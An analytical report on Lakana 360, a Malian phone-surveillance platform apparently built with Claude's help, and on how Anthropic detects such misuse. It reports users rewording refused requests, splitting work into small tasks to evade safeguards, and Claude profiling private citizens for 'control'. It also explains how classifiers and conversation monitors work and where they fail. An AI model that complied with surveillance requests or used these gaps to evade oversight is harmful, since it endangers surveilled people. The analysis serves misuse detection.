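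The insurgency is a weaker argument for keeping every record indefinitely. A newly discovered fighter's old call records may reveal who recruited him. But a fixed retention period of perhaps two years, with extensions for open cases, would preserve much of that benefit without keeping the mechanic's records for the rest of his life. The Covenant lets states suspend some rights, including privacy, in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Keeping a whole population's records indefinitely would be very hard to defend under that standard.

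A court order can have some value under military rule, even if judges approve whatever ANSE wants, because it creates a document with a name, an offence and a date. If a judge signed 10,000 orders in a month, somebody could later count them and question whether the judge had read them.

A government that stops requiring court orders before searches has to rely on review afterward. Reviewers need a log of the searches, as the Americans discovered when they tried to count the FBI's. They also need limits to compare the log with. If any officer may look up any number for any reason, even a perfect log of the search for the mechanic would show no violation.

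## Could the platform have been built without the AI assistant?

Anthropic's overview of its surveillance cases begins with the claim that AI "is now being used in place of an engineering workforce", and its first example is the consultant in Mali. The claim could mean that Claude replaced engineers whom ANSE would otherwise have hired, in which case Mali would have got a similar platform anyway, but later and at a higher price. It could also mean that Claude did the work of engineers whom ANSE could never have found or afforded, in which case Lakana 360 might not exist without Claude.

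Neither of Anthropic's other two examples shows which is right. One is a browser extension that Iranian actors built with Claude to collect people's identities from social networks, and it is much smaller than the Mali platform. The other is the Chinese religious-affairs office, where Claude took over the work of analysts, not engineers.

### What Anthropic would need to publish

Anthropic does not say how many hours the consultant worked, what the project cost, how skilled the consultant was, or how much of the code Claude wrote. These details would help determine whether the platform could have been built without Claude.

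Someone who knows the industry could compare the consultant's hours with the time a team would need. Three months of evenings would mean that Claude did a great deal, while several years of full-time work would suggest that a determined programmer might have managed without it. Anthropic probably knows something about how long the work took, because it can see when an account was active. Someone who knows the industry could also compare the consultant's fee with a surveillance company's quotation.

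Whether the platform could have been built without Claude may depend mostly on the consultant's skill. If the consultant had spent twenty years building billing systems for mobile operators, Claude mainly saved time, but if they had never seen a call detail record, Claude supplied knowledge that ANSE would otherwise have had to hire someone else to provide.

The share of the code that Claude wrote doesn't by itself show how much the project depended on Claude. Even if Claude wrote 95% of the lines, the project could still have depended on the consultant's design, or on one short program that connected the platform to a phone network. Programmers also build on other people's free software. The language model on ANSE's machines was almost certainly a finished product, and the voice recognition probably was too, so Claude would have had to connect these parts but not invent them.

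### What had to come from the state

| What the platform needs | What a coding assistant could do | What had to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, texts and call records | Write software to store and search them | A connection to the equipment of all three mobile operators |
| Computers | Advise on what to buy | Servers, storage for recorded calls, and processors that can run a language model |
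| Names and identities | Write software that matches phone numbers to people | Access to the civil registry and other state registries |
| Official backing | Draft letters and specifications | An authority that mobile operators and ministries would obey |

Without the items in the last column, the consultant would have had a well-designed but empty database. ANSE could probably obtain all of them without AI. The mobile operators may already have had interception equipment to comply with the cybercrime law. ANSE may have lacked software that made the data easy to use, which a coding assistant can help write.

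### How much software could one person build in early 2026?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by its "50% time horizon", the length of task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert, so a model with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled programmer five hours, however long the model itself needs.

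In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the figures closest to the period of the Mali case. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude the consultant used.

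Models have improved since then. Recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) calculates that the length of tasks that leading models can finish has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Someone starting the same project today would therefore have considerably more help than the consultant had.

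The trend is more reliable than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would give a range of about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models find tasks that take people two minutes almost as hard as those that take 30 minutes, so early progress looked faster than it was. This matters less for the consultant's models, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length above 30 minutes.

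A 12-hour horizon still allows longer projects, because the user can divide them into smaller tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a team would need 5,400 hours to write the software, or about three years of work for one person. That is 450 tasks of 12 hours each. If half of all attempts succeed, the consultant needs about 900 attempts. If describing each task and checking the result takes half an hour, that comes to 450 hours, or less than three months of full-time work. If checking takes two hours per attempt, it comes to 1,800 hours, or most of a year. Failures also tend to cluster, so some tasks might never succeed however often the consultant tried. But the example shows that one person could plausibly have done the work, though this depends heavily on how quickly that person could recognise bad code.

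METR's original tasks had answers that a computer could check, and models do worse on tasks without them. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Malo and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents also still struggle to configure and connect the many parts of a large business system.

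Some parts of Lakana 360 are easy to check, such as whether a search for a phone number returns the right calls. The inference of clandestine meetings is harder to check, because the program could run without error messages and still mistake passengers on the same bus for people meeting secretly. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who, while supervising a coding agent, noticed that a calculation was physically invalid even though the program had passed its numerical tests. The consultant would have needed similar expertise in phone data to notice that kind of mistake. Claude could plausibly have helped one person build every feature that Anthropic lists, but some of those features may work badly.

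### What governments could already get

Pakistan bought much of its surveillance system from foreign companies. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) describes the country's Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), based on a year-long investigation. The telecoms regulator requires private phone companies to install LIMS on their networks for use by the armed forces and the main spy agency, the ISI. By entering a phone number, they can intercept that phone's calls and text messages and track its location. They can also see which websites the user visits, though not the content of encrypted pages.

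Two companies supplied most of the technology for Pakistan's phone-surveillance system. Utimaco, from Germany, supplied the part that sifts through the phone companies' data, and Datafusion, from the United Arab Emirates, supplied the monitoring centre that officials use to see the results. Pakistani law requires warrants, but Amnesty International found that the authorities often ignore such safeguards. A second system, a national firewall that can block websites and VPNs, uses technology from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, with components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France.

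Amnesty International says LIMS lets Pakistan's government spy on more than four million people at any given time. The number could be higher because the authorities have ordered all four major mobile operators to connect, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of 25 million for Mali, because it estimates how many people LIMS can monitor at once, while Anthropic's is roughly the number of SIMs on the three networks. Storing a short record of everybody's calls takes far less equipment than recording the calls, and Anthropic doesn't say how many calls Lakana 360 can record at once.

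Iran's system depended more on orders to its phone companies. The Intercept's *Hacked Documents* (2022) revealed a program called SIAM, using files from someone who claimed to have hacked the Iranian mobile company Ariantel. SIAM has about 40 functions and gives the telecoms regulator direct access to the phone companies' systems. The regulator can retrieve a customer's call records, list every phone connected to a particular cell tower, and cut a phone off from the internet. It can also force a phone onto the old 2G network, where calls are easier to intercept. SIAM records the handset's identification number, so changing the SIM card may not hide the user.

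Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023), an analysis of the same files by researchers at the University of Toronto, found that the system had no means of handling legal warrants. One component collected call records in bulk, and another checked everyone who registered for a SIM against a national database of subscribers. The files showed advanced negotiations with companies based in Russia, the United Kingdom and Canada, but contained no signed contracts. In one email, the regulator complained to Ariantel about frequent interruptions to its service, which suggests that at least Ariantel was connected. Citizen Lab could not tell how much of the design Iran had implemented.

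The emails about SIAM run to August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iran had therefore designed a system with direct access to the networks, bulk call records, location searches and no warrant check before AI coding assistants could do much. Lakana 360 appears to add voice matching and dossiers written by a language model, which may make the data much easier to use but don't change where it comes from.

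Pakistan and Iran are much larger than Mali and can spend more. Guinea, Mali's neighbour, is a closer comparison. Africa Intelligence's *Doumbouya strengthens cybersecurity providers to keep closer eye on opponents* (2026) reports that Guinea's government called in specialist firms in June to strengthen the regulator that monitors calls and internet networks, as a crackdown on the opposition intensified. Small West African governments can evidently find companies willing to do this kind of work, though no public source gives a price for a platform like Lakana 360.

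Surveillance companies use AI models too. Anthropic banned the account of one vendor, S2T, in June 2026, when its work was at the pilot stage. S2T was building several systems under different brand names, probably for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. It gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and had it estimate each writer's location, political leanings and place in one of six groups, such as "clerical", "military" or "youth". The system then produced briefings in formal Arabic that recommended arguments for the government to use against its critics. S2T had also created more than 255 fake accounts, apparently for later use. The company advertised surveillance products before these models existed, so it didn't need Claude to enter the business. But if AI lowers its costs, it may be able to sell to governments that couldn't afford its products before.

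### Why build instead of buying?

Malo and colleagues set out the costs an organisation has to compare when choosing whether to buy or build software. Buying involves the price, the work of connecting the software to existing systems, administration, and dependence on the seller. Building involves writing and testing the code, moving data across, running and maintaining the program, and the expected cost of failures. Malo and colleagues cite a survey of organisations in which 32% of respondents said they had decided against at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. However, purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment. Malo and colleagues expect customers to replace small, self-contained programs first and large, deeply integrated systems much later.

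Lakana 360 would be one of the hard cases because it connects to three phone networks and several state registries. But ANSE can tolerate software that an ordinary customer, such as a bank, would have to reject. A bank whose software wrongly accuses a client of fraud may lose the client and pay compensation, whereas if Lakana 360 wrongly links a mechanic to an armed group, most of the harm falls on the mechanic. Building the platform itself also gives ANSE more control. It could ask a consultant to remove the court-order check from the dossier component, while a foreign company might refuse, charge for the change, or worry about its export licence.

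### Two earlier cases

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes the closest precedent, a case named "Peer Review" in which the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. The users wrote in Chinese during Chinese business hours and apparently typed their requests by hand. They used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a tool, the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and reported them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that these reports had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

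One account used ChatGPT to edit and debug code that appeared to belong to this tool. The model most often named in the code to analyse the posts was a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on the company's models, but it couldn't verify the sales pitches or see whether anyone had put the code into use. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) reports that Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said it was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind that the company had uncovered.

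In both "Peer Review" and the Mali project, a commercial assistant helped build a tool that ran on another model. The assistant's share of the work seems to have been much smaller in "Peer Review". OpenAI mentions editing and debugging, while Anthropic calls Claude the "primary engineering workforce" in Mali. Coding assistants improved greatly between the two cases, which makes this difference believable, but the companies may also have described similar work in different terms. The Chinese tool needed only social media posts, so its makers could have built it without a phone company's help.

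In the second case, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-30005, an Iranian user who had collected information on US naval forces also developed software for Iranian state systems from the same account. That work included using Claude to design parts of a domestic mass-surveillance platform that combined automatic number-plate readers with the interception of phone identifiers. Matching a passing car's plate with the phones nearby could suggest who was travelling in it, even if the car belonged to someone else. The user also built tools to analyse the membership of a private Telegram group of 244 people.

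Anthropic banned the account but doesn't name the platform or say whether Iran finished it. Claude designed only components of the platform, apparently as part of a larger state project. Iran had also planned systems such as SIAM without this kind of help, so Claude probably made the work faster or cheaper for a government that could have done it anyway.

### Cheaper surveillance, or more governments able to do it?

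Jacob Klein's view that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing its targets fits the Iranian cases as well as the Chinese ones. Each government had pursued the same communities for years and had large security services long before it had coding assistants.

But lower costs could also change which governments can run such systems and who can build them. Klein's view concerns the people under surveillance, so it doesn't rule this out. Klein also told Axios that individual officials and contractors can increasingly automate work that used to require teams of analysts. In Iran, according to Anthropic, a provincial unit in Qom used Claude as "its engineering department", so it could make its own tools without waiting for the capital to supply them.

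Mali is the best evidence that AI widens access, but it is only one case. The evidence would be much stronger if ANSE had previously asked for quotes and found them too expensive, or if a vendor had refused to sell to it, but nothing public shows either. Anthropic also sees only people who use Claude, so it can't tell how many governments bought similar platforms from ordinary companies during the same months.

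The Malian government could probably have got a national phone-surveillance system without a coding assistant, because it controlled access to the data and other governments had already done so. It is much less likely that a single consultant could have written such a broad platform alone. Claude therefore probably affected who could build Lakana 360, and at what price, more than whether Mali could have such a system. This still matters for governments with less money, because if one local programmer can do the work of a vendor's team, a security service can afford a custom system, and have it changed on request, on a budget too small to interest a large company.

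A platform built with an AI assistant is also harder for outsiders to discover. Amnesty International identified the suppliers of LIMS by searching commercial trade databases, which list goods that companies ship across borders. Software that a consultant in Bamako writes with an online assistant would not appear in those databases. The servers might still appear in customs records, but they would look like any other servers.

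## How does an AI provider detect this kind of use?

Every request to Claude passes through Anthropic's computers, so the company was better placed to discover Lakana 360 than a journalist or a customs officer. Its rules prohibit using Claude for surveillance or profiling without people's consent. Anthropic does not say what led it to the consultant's account, but several detection methods it has described in other documents could have exposed the project.

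### Refusals by the model

The model can decline a request before anyone at the company knows about it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Claude learns in training to decline harmful illegal work and to recognise attempts to write malicious code. Whether it recognises a surveillance project depends on how much the user reveals. A request like "Make this search run faster on 25 million rows" doesn't show the purpose the way "Profile this opposition politician from his phone records" does.

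A model can learn more about a user's purpose by asking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports that the model tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than its predecessors, for instance by asking what a program is for before working on it. Anthropic also updated the long test conversations about tracking and surveillance that it uses to check new models.

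But the model can't verify the answer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a 2025 extortion case in which a hacker gave Claude a standing instruction file with a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model behind both accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. State surveillance makes this problem worse, because a consultant who claims to have the government's permission may be telling the truth.

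A refusal can also leave useful evidence. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the state's term for suppressing unrest. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anyone reading the record would see both requests, and the purpose is clearer in the refused one. Anthropic doesn't say whether this refusal, or any other, prompted an investigation.

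### Automatic filters

Anthropic also runs separate models, called classifiers, that check conversations as they happen. Each is a version of Claude instructed or specially trained to recognise one type of violation, and several can check the same conversation. If a classifier detects a likely violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer with added instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

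Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones, particularly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Such rules would be harder to write for surveillance software. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a mobile operator's billing department routinely uses code that searches call detail records.

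A filter can easily confuse the two kinds of work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a study by Anthropic, found that the company's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs. The researchers suspected that the personal details in a CV resembled the targeting and tracking that Anthropic bans. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networks, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. The classifiers have probably improved since 2024, but a delivery company and a secret police force could still use the same kind of program to match names to phone numbers.

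When targets are rare, false alerts can outnumber correct ones, as they do in searches of phone records. Suppose that 100 of 10 million accounts are building surveillance systems, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 95 of those 100 accounts and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct.

### Summaries of many conversations

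A large software project may look harmless in any single session. A mobile operator might want a program to read call detail records, a bank might want a way to compare voice recordings, and a health ministry might want a link to a civil registry. If one user asks for all three in separate sessions and then asks to make the court-order field optional, someone who has seen all four requests will have little doubt that the software is for surveillance.

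Anthropic has a method for combining such requests, called hierarchical summarisation. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described it in February 2025. A language model writes a short summary of each exchange, covering what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, rating the potential harm and citing the exchanges behind its conclusions.

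The rating determines which reports go to a human reviewer. If the reviewer agrees that a report looks worrying, they open the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. When staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. They had no such figures for the reports on whole accounts, which are harder to check because they contain more inference.

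The method can also detect harms that its instructions don't mention. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Context can also clear people. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier had flagged some conversations, but when the system reviewed several together, they turned out to be harmless discussions of current events.

Sumers and colleagues built the system to monitor Claude when it operates a computer's screen and mouse. By August 2025 Anthropic was also using it to look for harmful hacking. The system would suit a long coding project like the consultant's, but Anthropic does not say whether it was used there.

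Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues introduced in December 2024, searches for patterns across many users instead of within one account. It extracts the topic of each conversation, groups similar conversations, and uses a model to give each group a title and summary. Analysts can browse the groups on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded they were working together, and removed them. Clio would be much less likely to find a lone consultant. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse, because it identifies only patterns that recur across many conversations.

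Both methods need stored conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that checking each exchange and immediately deleting it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days with Claude Fable 5. A platform like Lakana 360 could easily take longer than that to build, so an investigator might see only the latest month of work. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic keeps some data longer.

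### Account details

Payment information, internet addresses and other account details can also expose a user. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical use and looks for anomalies such as sudden spikes. It has also begun asking some users to prove their identity, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved comparison of two versions of the company's help page.

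These details are most useful for connecting accounts. In the Chinese "stability maintenance" campaign, two of the three operations used the same commercial VPN exit node, the server through which VPN traffic reaches the open internet. Thousands of unrelated customers may share such a server, so this is weak evidence of a connection by itself. In another Chinese case, shared infrastructure helped Anthropic link a second group of accounts to the same user with high confidence.

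In the Mali case, an address and a payment card from Bamako could have suggested where the consultant worked, but they wouldn't have revealed the customer. Account details can also point to the wrong party. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude. These requests included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. Anthropic thought the user who sent it probably belonged to the Chinese military, but that user had no Anthropic account and presumably didn't know that Claude was involved.

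### Investigators, slips and tips

Anthropic's threat intelligence team determines what a suspicious account is really doing. It compares the company's data with outside sources, including news reports, public code and hacker forums. Users can also report abuse, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), but this is unlikely to help with secret surveillance. A Malian whose calls ANSE recorded wouldn't know about the recording or which company's AI had helped to write the software.

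Users often identify themselves. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so staff at three Iranian state propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open accounts. But they repeatedly named their locations, employers and jobs in their conversations, and some of their documents carried official footers. Someone who wants a planning document for a ministry has to tell the assistant which ministry it is for. The consultant building software for ANSE probably had to give similar details.

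Such names can be false, so investigators look for confirmation elsewhere. In the Iranian cases, Anthropic used public sources to confirm some people's roles, and account data helped link one operation to an official. In a Russian case, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched word for word text that Claude had written. Lakana 360 has no public output to compare, so this kind of confirmation is much harder.

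Other investigations began with a tip. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was using Claude to write propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic learned of the network from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, outside investigators who study the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The investigators' reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. In 2025, Anthropic used public reporting to find many accounts belonging to North Koreans who held remote jobs under false pretences, and found more by exchanging intelligence privately.

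| Case | What led Anthropic to it | What helped trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | The investigators' reporting and Anthropic's own inquiry |
| Coordinated political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | A repeated template; the person's identity is unknown |
| Iranian state propaganda | Internal investigation | Institutions named in conversation, official footers, public sources and account data |
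| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Existing investigations in the region | Shared hosting that led back to one account |
| Lakana 360 | Not stated | Not stated |

In its September report, Anthropic usually explains how it found the influence operations, but not how it found the surveillance cases. So the fact that it doesn't mention a tip about Mali isn't evidence that it found the consultant by itself. A classifier may have flagged a request for a dossier, a summary may have brought together the separate parts of the project, or someone in Bamako may have told the company.

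In OpenAI's "Peer Review" case, the sales pitches that users asked ChatGPT to edit revealed the purpose of their work. Like the Iranians, these users wanted help presenting their work.

### Bans and shared findings

When Anthropic confirms a case, it bans the accounts and uses what it learned to find similar ones. After the 2025 extortion case, it began building a classifier specifically for that type of activity and gave technical details to partners. It says it also set up new detections after the Mali case, but it doesn't say what they detect.

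Very few bans follow this kind of investigation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, compared with 690,000 in the same period of 2025. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where the company doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't measure how common surveillance projects are. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. The error rate for all bans may be different, because people with good grounds may be more likely to appeal, and others may open a new account instead.

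Sharing information helps because each company sees a different part of an operation. OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned a user who had come back after earlier abuse of OpenAI's service, and it led Anthropic to someone producing political posts in batches of 50. In July 2026, Microsoft reported on a way to deliver malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method and built much of its operation with Claude.

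Disclosure varies between the companies and between sections of a single report. OpenAI named the open-weight model that appeared in the "Peer Review" code, while Anthropic named the Malian platform and its customer but not the models inside the platform. According to The Next Web, Anthropic did not name the institutions, countries or biological agents in its biological cases. Withholding details can protect people who may have done nothing wrong and avoid helping imitators, but it also leaves outsiders with less information to check.

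Deciding whom to warn is harder when the customer is a state. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about surveillance operations with industry partners and authorities "as appropriate", but in Mali the authorities were probably the customer. A warning would have been more useful to the three mobile operators and Malian human rights groups, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it contacted them. It does report sharing details of the S2T case with partners who track companies that sell surveillance.

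### The privacy cost of looking

To discover that a consultant is building software to read other people's messages, Anthropic has to examine the consultant's messages to Claude, along with the work of many people who are doing nothing wrong. For example, a Malian lawyer might use Claude to analyse leaked call records and prove that the state had spied on a client. Her files would contain phone numbers, locations and the names of opposition figures, much like the consultant's, and a reviewer might have to read much of her confidential work to distinguish it from the consultant's.

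Anthropic's main safeguard is to have software review conversations first and to limit what people see. Only a small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations, in a secure environment, and the same access restrictions apply to the summaries. The company doesn't automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone. Tamkin and colleagues argue that the monitoring is justified because tests before a model's release can't anticipate every misuse, but they accept that some users may find a system like Clio invasive.

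Clio's strongest privacy result does not apply when Anthropic uses the tool to look for abuse. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Clio's final output contained no private information, but this was after steps that discard groups of conversations from only a few accounts and remove any remaining private details. Anthropic skips those steps in abuse searches because it needs to know whose account is involved. In those searches, users' privacy depends on the limits on staff access.

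People outside the company may also want access to stored conversations. Anthropic reports that it received 0 to 99 national security requests from the US government in 2024, covering 0 to 99 accounts. US agencies can ask the company to preserve data for 90 days while they seek the authority to obtain it. Forrester warns that storing data for safety monitoring is now closely tied to "potential government visibility". A dissident who trusts Anthropic's reviewers may still worry about who else could obtain the records.

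The company can pass on information itself. Boguslaw, writing in The American Prospect, criticises Anthropic for reporting a man to the San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show the police his messages, citing its own policy. Boguslaw sees the report as policing people for things they haven't done, although a company that ignored such a message would also face criticism. Most of the article is about Anthropic's security staff tracking protests and activists, which is separate from monitoring Claude conversations. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

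Large customers have won more control over their data than individuals have. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, banks and other regulated firms objected mainly to who would review their data, because strict rules govern who may see it. Under the system Anthropic announced in September, eligible companies can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still scans the logs, but it sends any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

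This arrangement works well against a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the customer wants to know about both. It would not work if the customer itself were responsible for the misuse. If an intelligence service had such an arrangement, for example, a warning about illegal surveillance would go to the people who had ordered it. The consultant appears to have been an ordinary subscriber, and nothing suggests that ANSE had an arrangement of this kind.

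## What can the provider not see or stop?

Anthropic could read the consultant's requests and the code Claude wrote, but its ban came too late to stop the platform. The company doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that surveillance software consists mostly of ordinary parts, which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what they are for.

### Ordinary code

Many businesses need components like the three below.

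| Component | Ordinary use | Use in a surveillance platform | Context that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database search that lists every call from one number, in date order | A mobile operator answers a customer who disputes a bill | An officer studies a person's contacts | Whether the records come from one company's customers or from several competing networks |
| A map that sends an alert when a device crosses a boundary | A delivery firm learns that a van has left the depot | An officer learns that someone on a watch list has left Bamako | Who owns the device, and whether the person carrying it knows about the alerts |
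| A program that scores how alike two voices sound | A bank checks that a caller is the account holder | An officer looks for a suspect who has changed SIM cards | Whether the program checks one customer who has agreed to it or searches everybody's calls |

The code in each row could be identical for both uses. The source of the data is often the best clue. A mobile operator's billing department has little reason to search its competitors' call records. A program that reads from all three Malian networks could still belong to the telecoms regulator, which might want to count dropped calls or look for fraud. But the regulator wouldn't need the text of messages or a link to the civil registry for either task.

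A coding assistant may never see these clues, because programmers often describe a database by its column names and test the program on invented records. Responsible companies do this to keep their customers' data away from outside services, so a provider can't treat missing context as a sign of guilt.

The same problem arises in conversation. Anthropic describes another case in its September report, in which a Chinese studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

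The same biological knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and so can't allow all the benefits while preventing the harm. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. Proof that a virologist works at a children's hospital, for example, is reassuring. Vetting would help less with state surveillance, because confirming that the consultant worked for ANSE would only have shown who was going to use the software.

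### When users made their purpose plain

Ambiguous code explains only some of the failures that Anthropic reports. In the case it tracks as GTG-34007, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked Iranian units. Both units fed information into Arman, a central system where each person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software.

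One of those pieces of software was a web interface for Arman itself. A case-management system could pass for ordinary office software if no one noticed its field for a person's beliefs. Other tools are harder to mistake for something harmless. One unit used Claude to build a fake page for stealing national ID details and a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool while collecting people's identities. Anthropic doesn't say how the users described these tools, so it is unclear whether Claude missed an obvious warning or the users gave it an innocent explanation.

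The users in GTG-14021, the Chinese "stability maintenance" campaign, were often open about their work. One group wrote a manual with a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for China's national security apparatus. In one of the three operations, after the user got past the refusal over the weekly report, Claude sorted the ten private citizens into categories that included interception before they could petition the authorities, coercive questioning, and close monitoring of their movements and communications.

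In another of the three operations, which Anthropic doesn't identify, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Anthropic considers some of the requests in this campaign especially serious. A local state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

A better classifier or better training might have stopped much of this, because the purpose was in the text. Anthropic says it is using these cases to develop new safeguards and train its models. The billing-system problem is harder to solve, because even a system that understood the text perfectly would lack the facts needed to decide.

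Anthropic also found in a separate Iranian case that its safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks.

Readers can't tell from these cases how often the safeguards fail overall. Anthropic chose the ones it considered most notable and novel, and it had eventually caught all of them. The report would not include a project that its filters and investigators all missed.

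### After the software leaves

Suppose an officer in Bamako enters the motorcycle mechanic's number into Lakana 360 today. ANSE's servers find the records, the local model writes the dossier, and the officer reads it. If the platform works as Anthropic describes, none of this passes through Anthropic's computers, so the company can't learn whose number the officer entered, whether the dossier was accurate, or whether anyone then went to the mechanic's house.

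The developer of the local model probably can't see any of this either. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without an account, so its developer has no account to suspend. ANSE could also replace the model with a newer one without telling anybody.

This is why Anthropic's ban didn't affect the installed platform. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group built a simulation toolkit that works offline and doesn't need Claude.

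### How good are the alternatives?

A banned user can also continue the work with an open-weight model, and Jacob Klein told Axios that some have done so. How much they lose by switching depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer or its partners.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took open-weight models' scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index. For cybersecurity skills, Barry used a separate Epoch AI index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in October in *The Epoch Brief*.

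| What the index measures | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot | 93 days |
| General ability, US models only, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Several over the period | 4 months |
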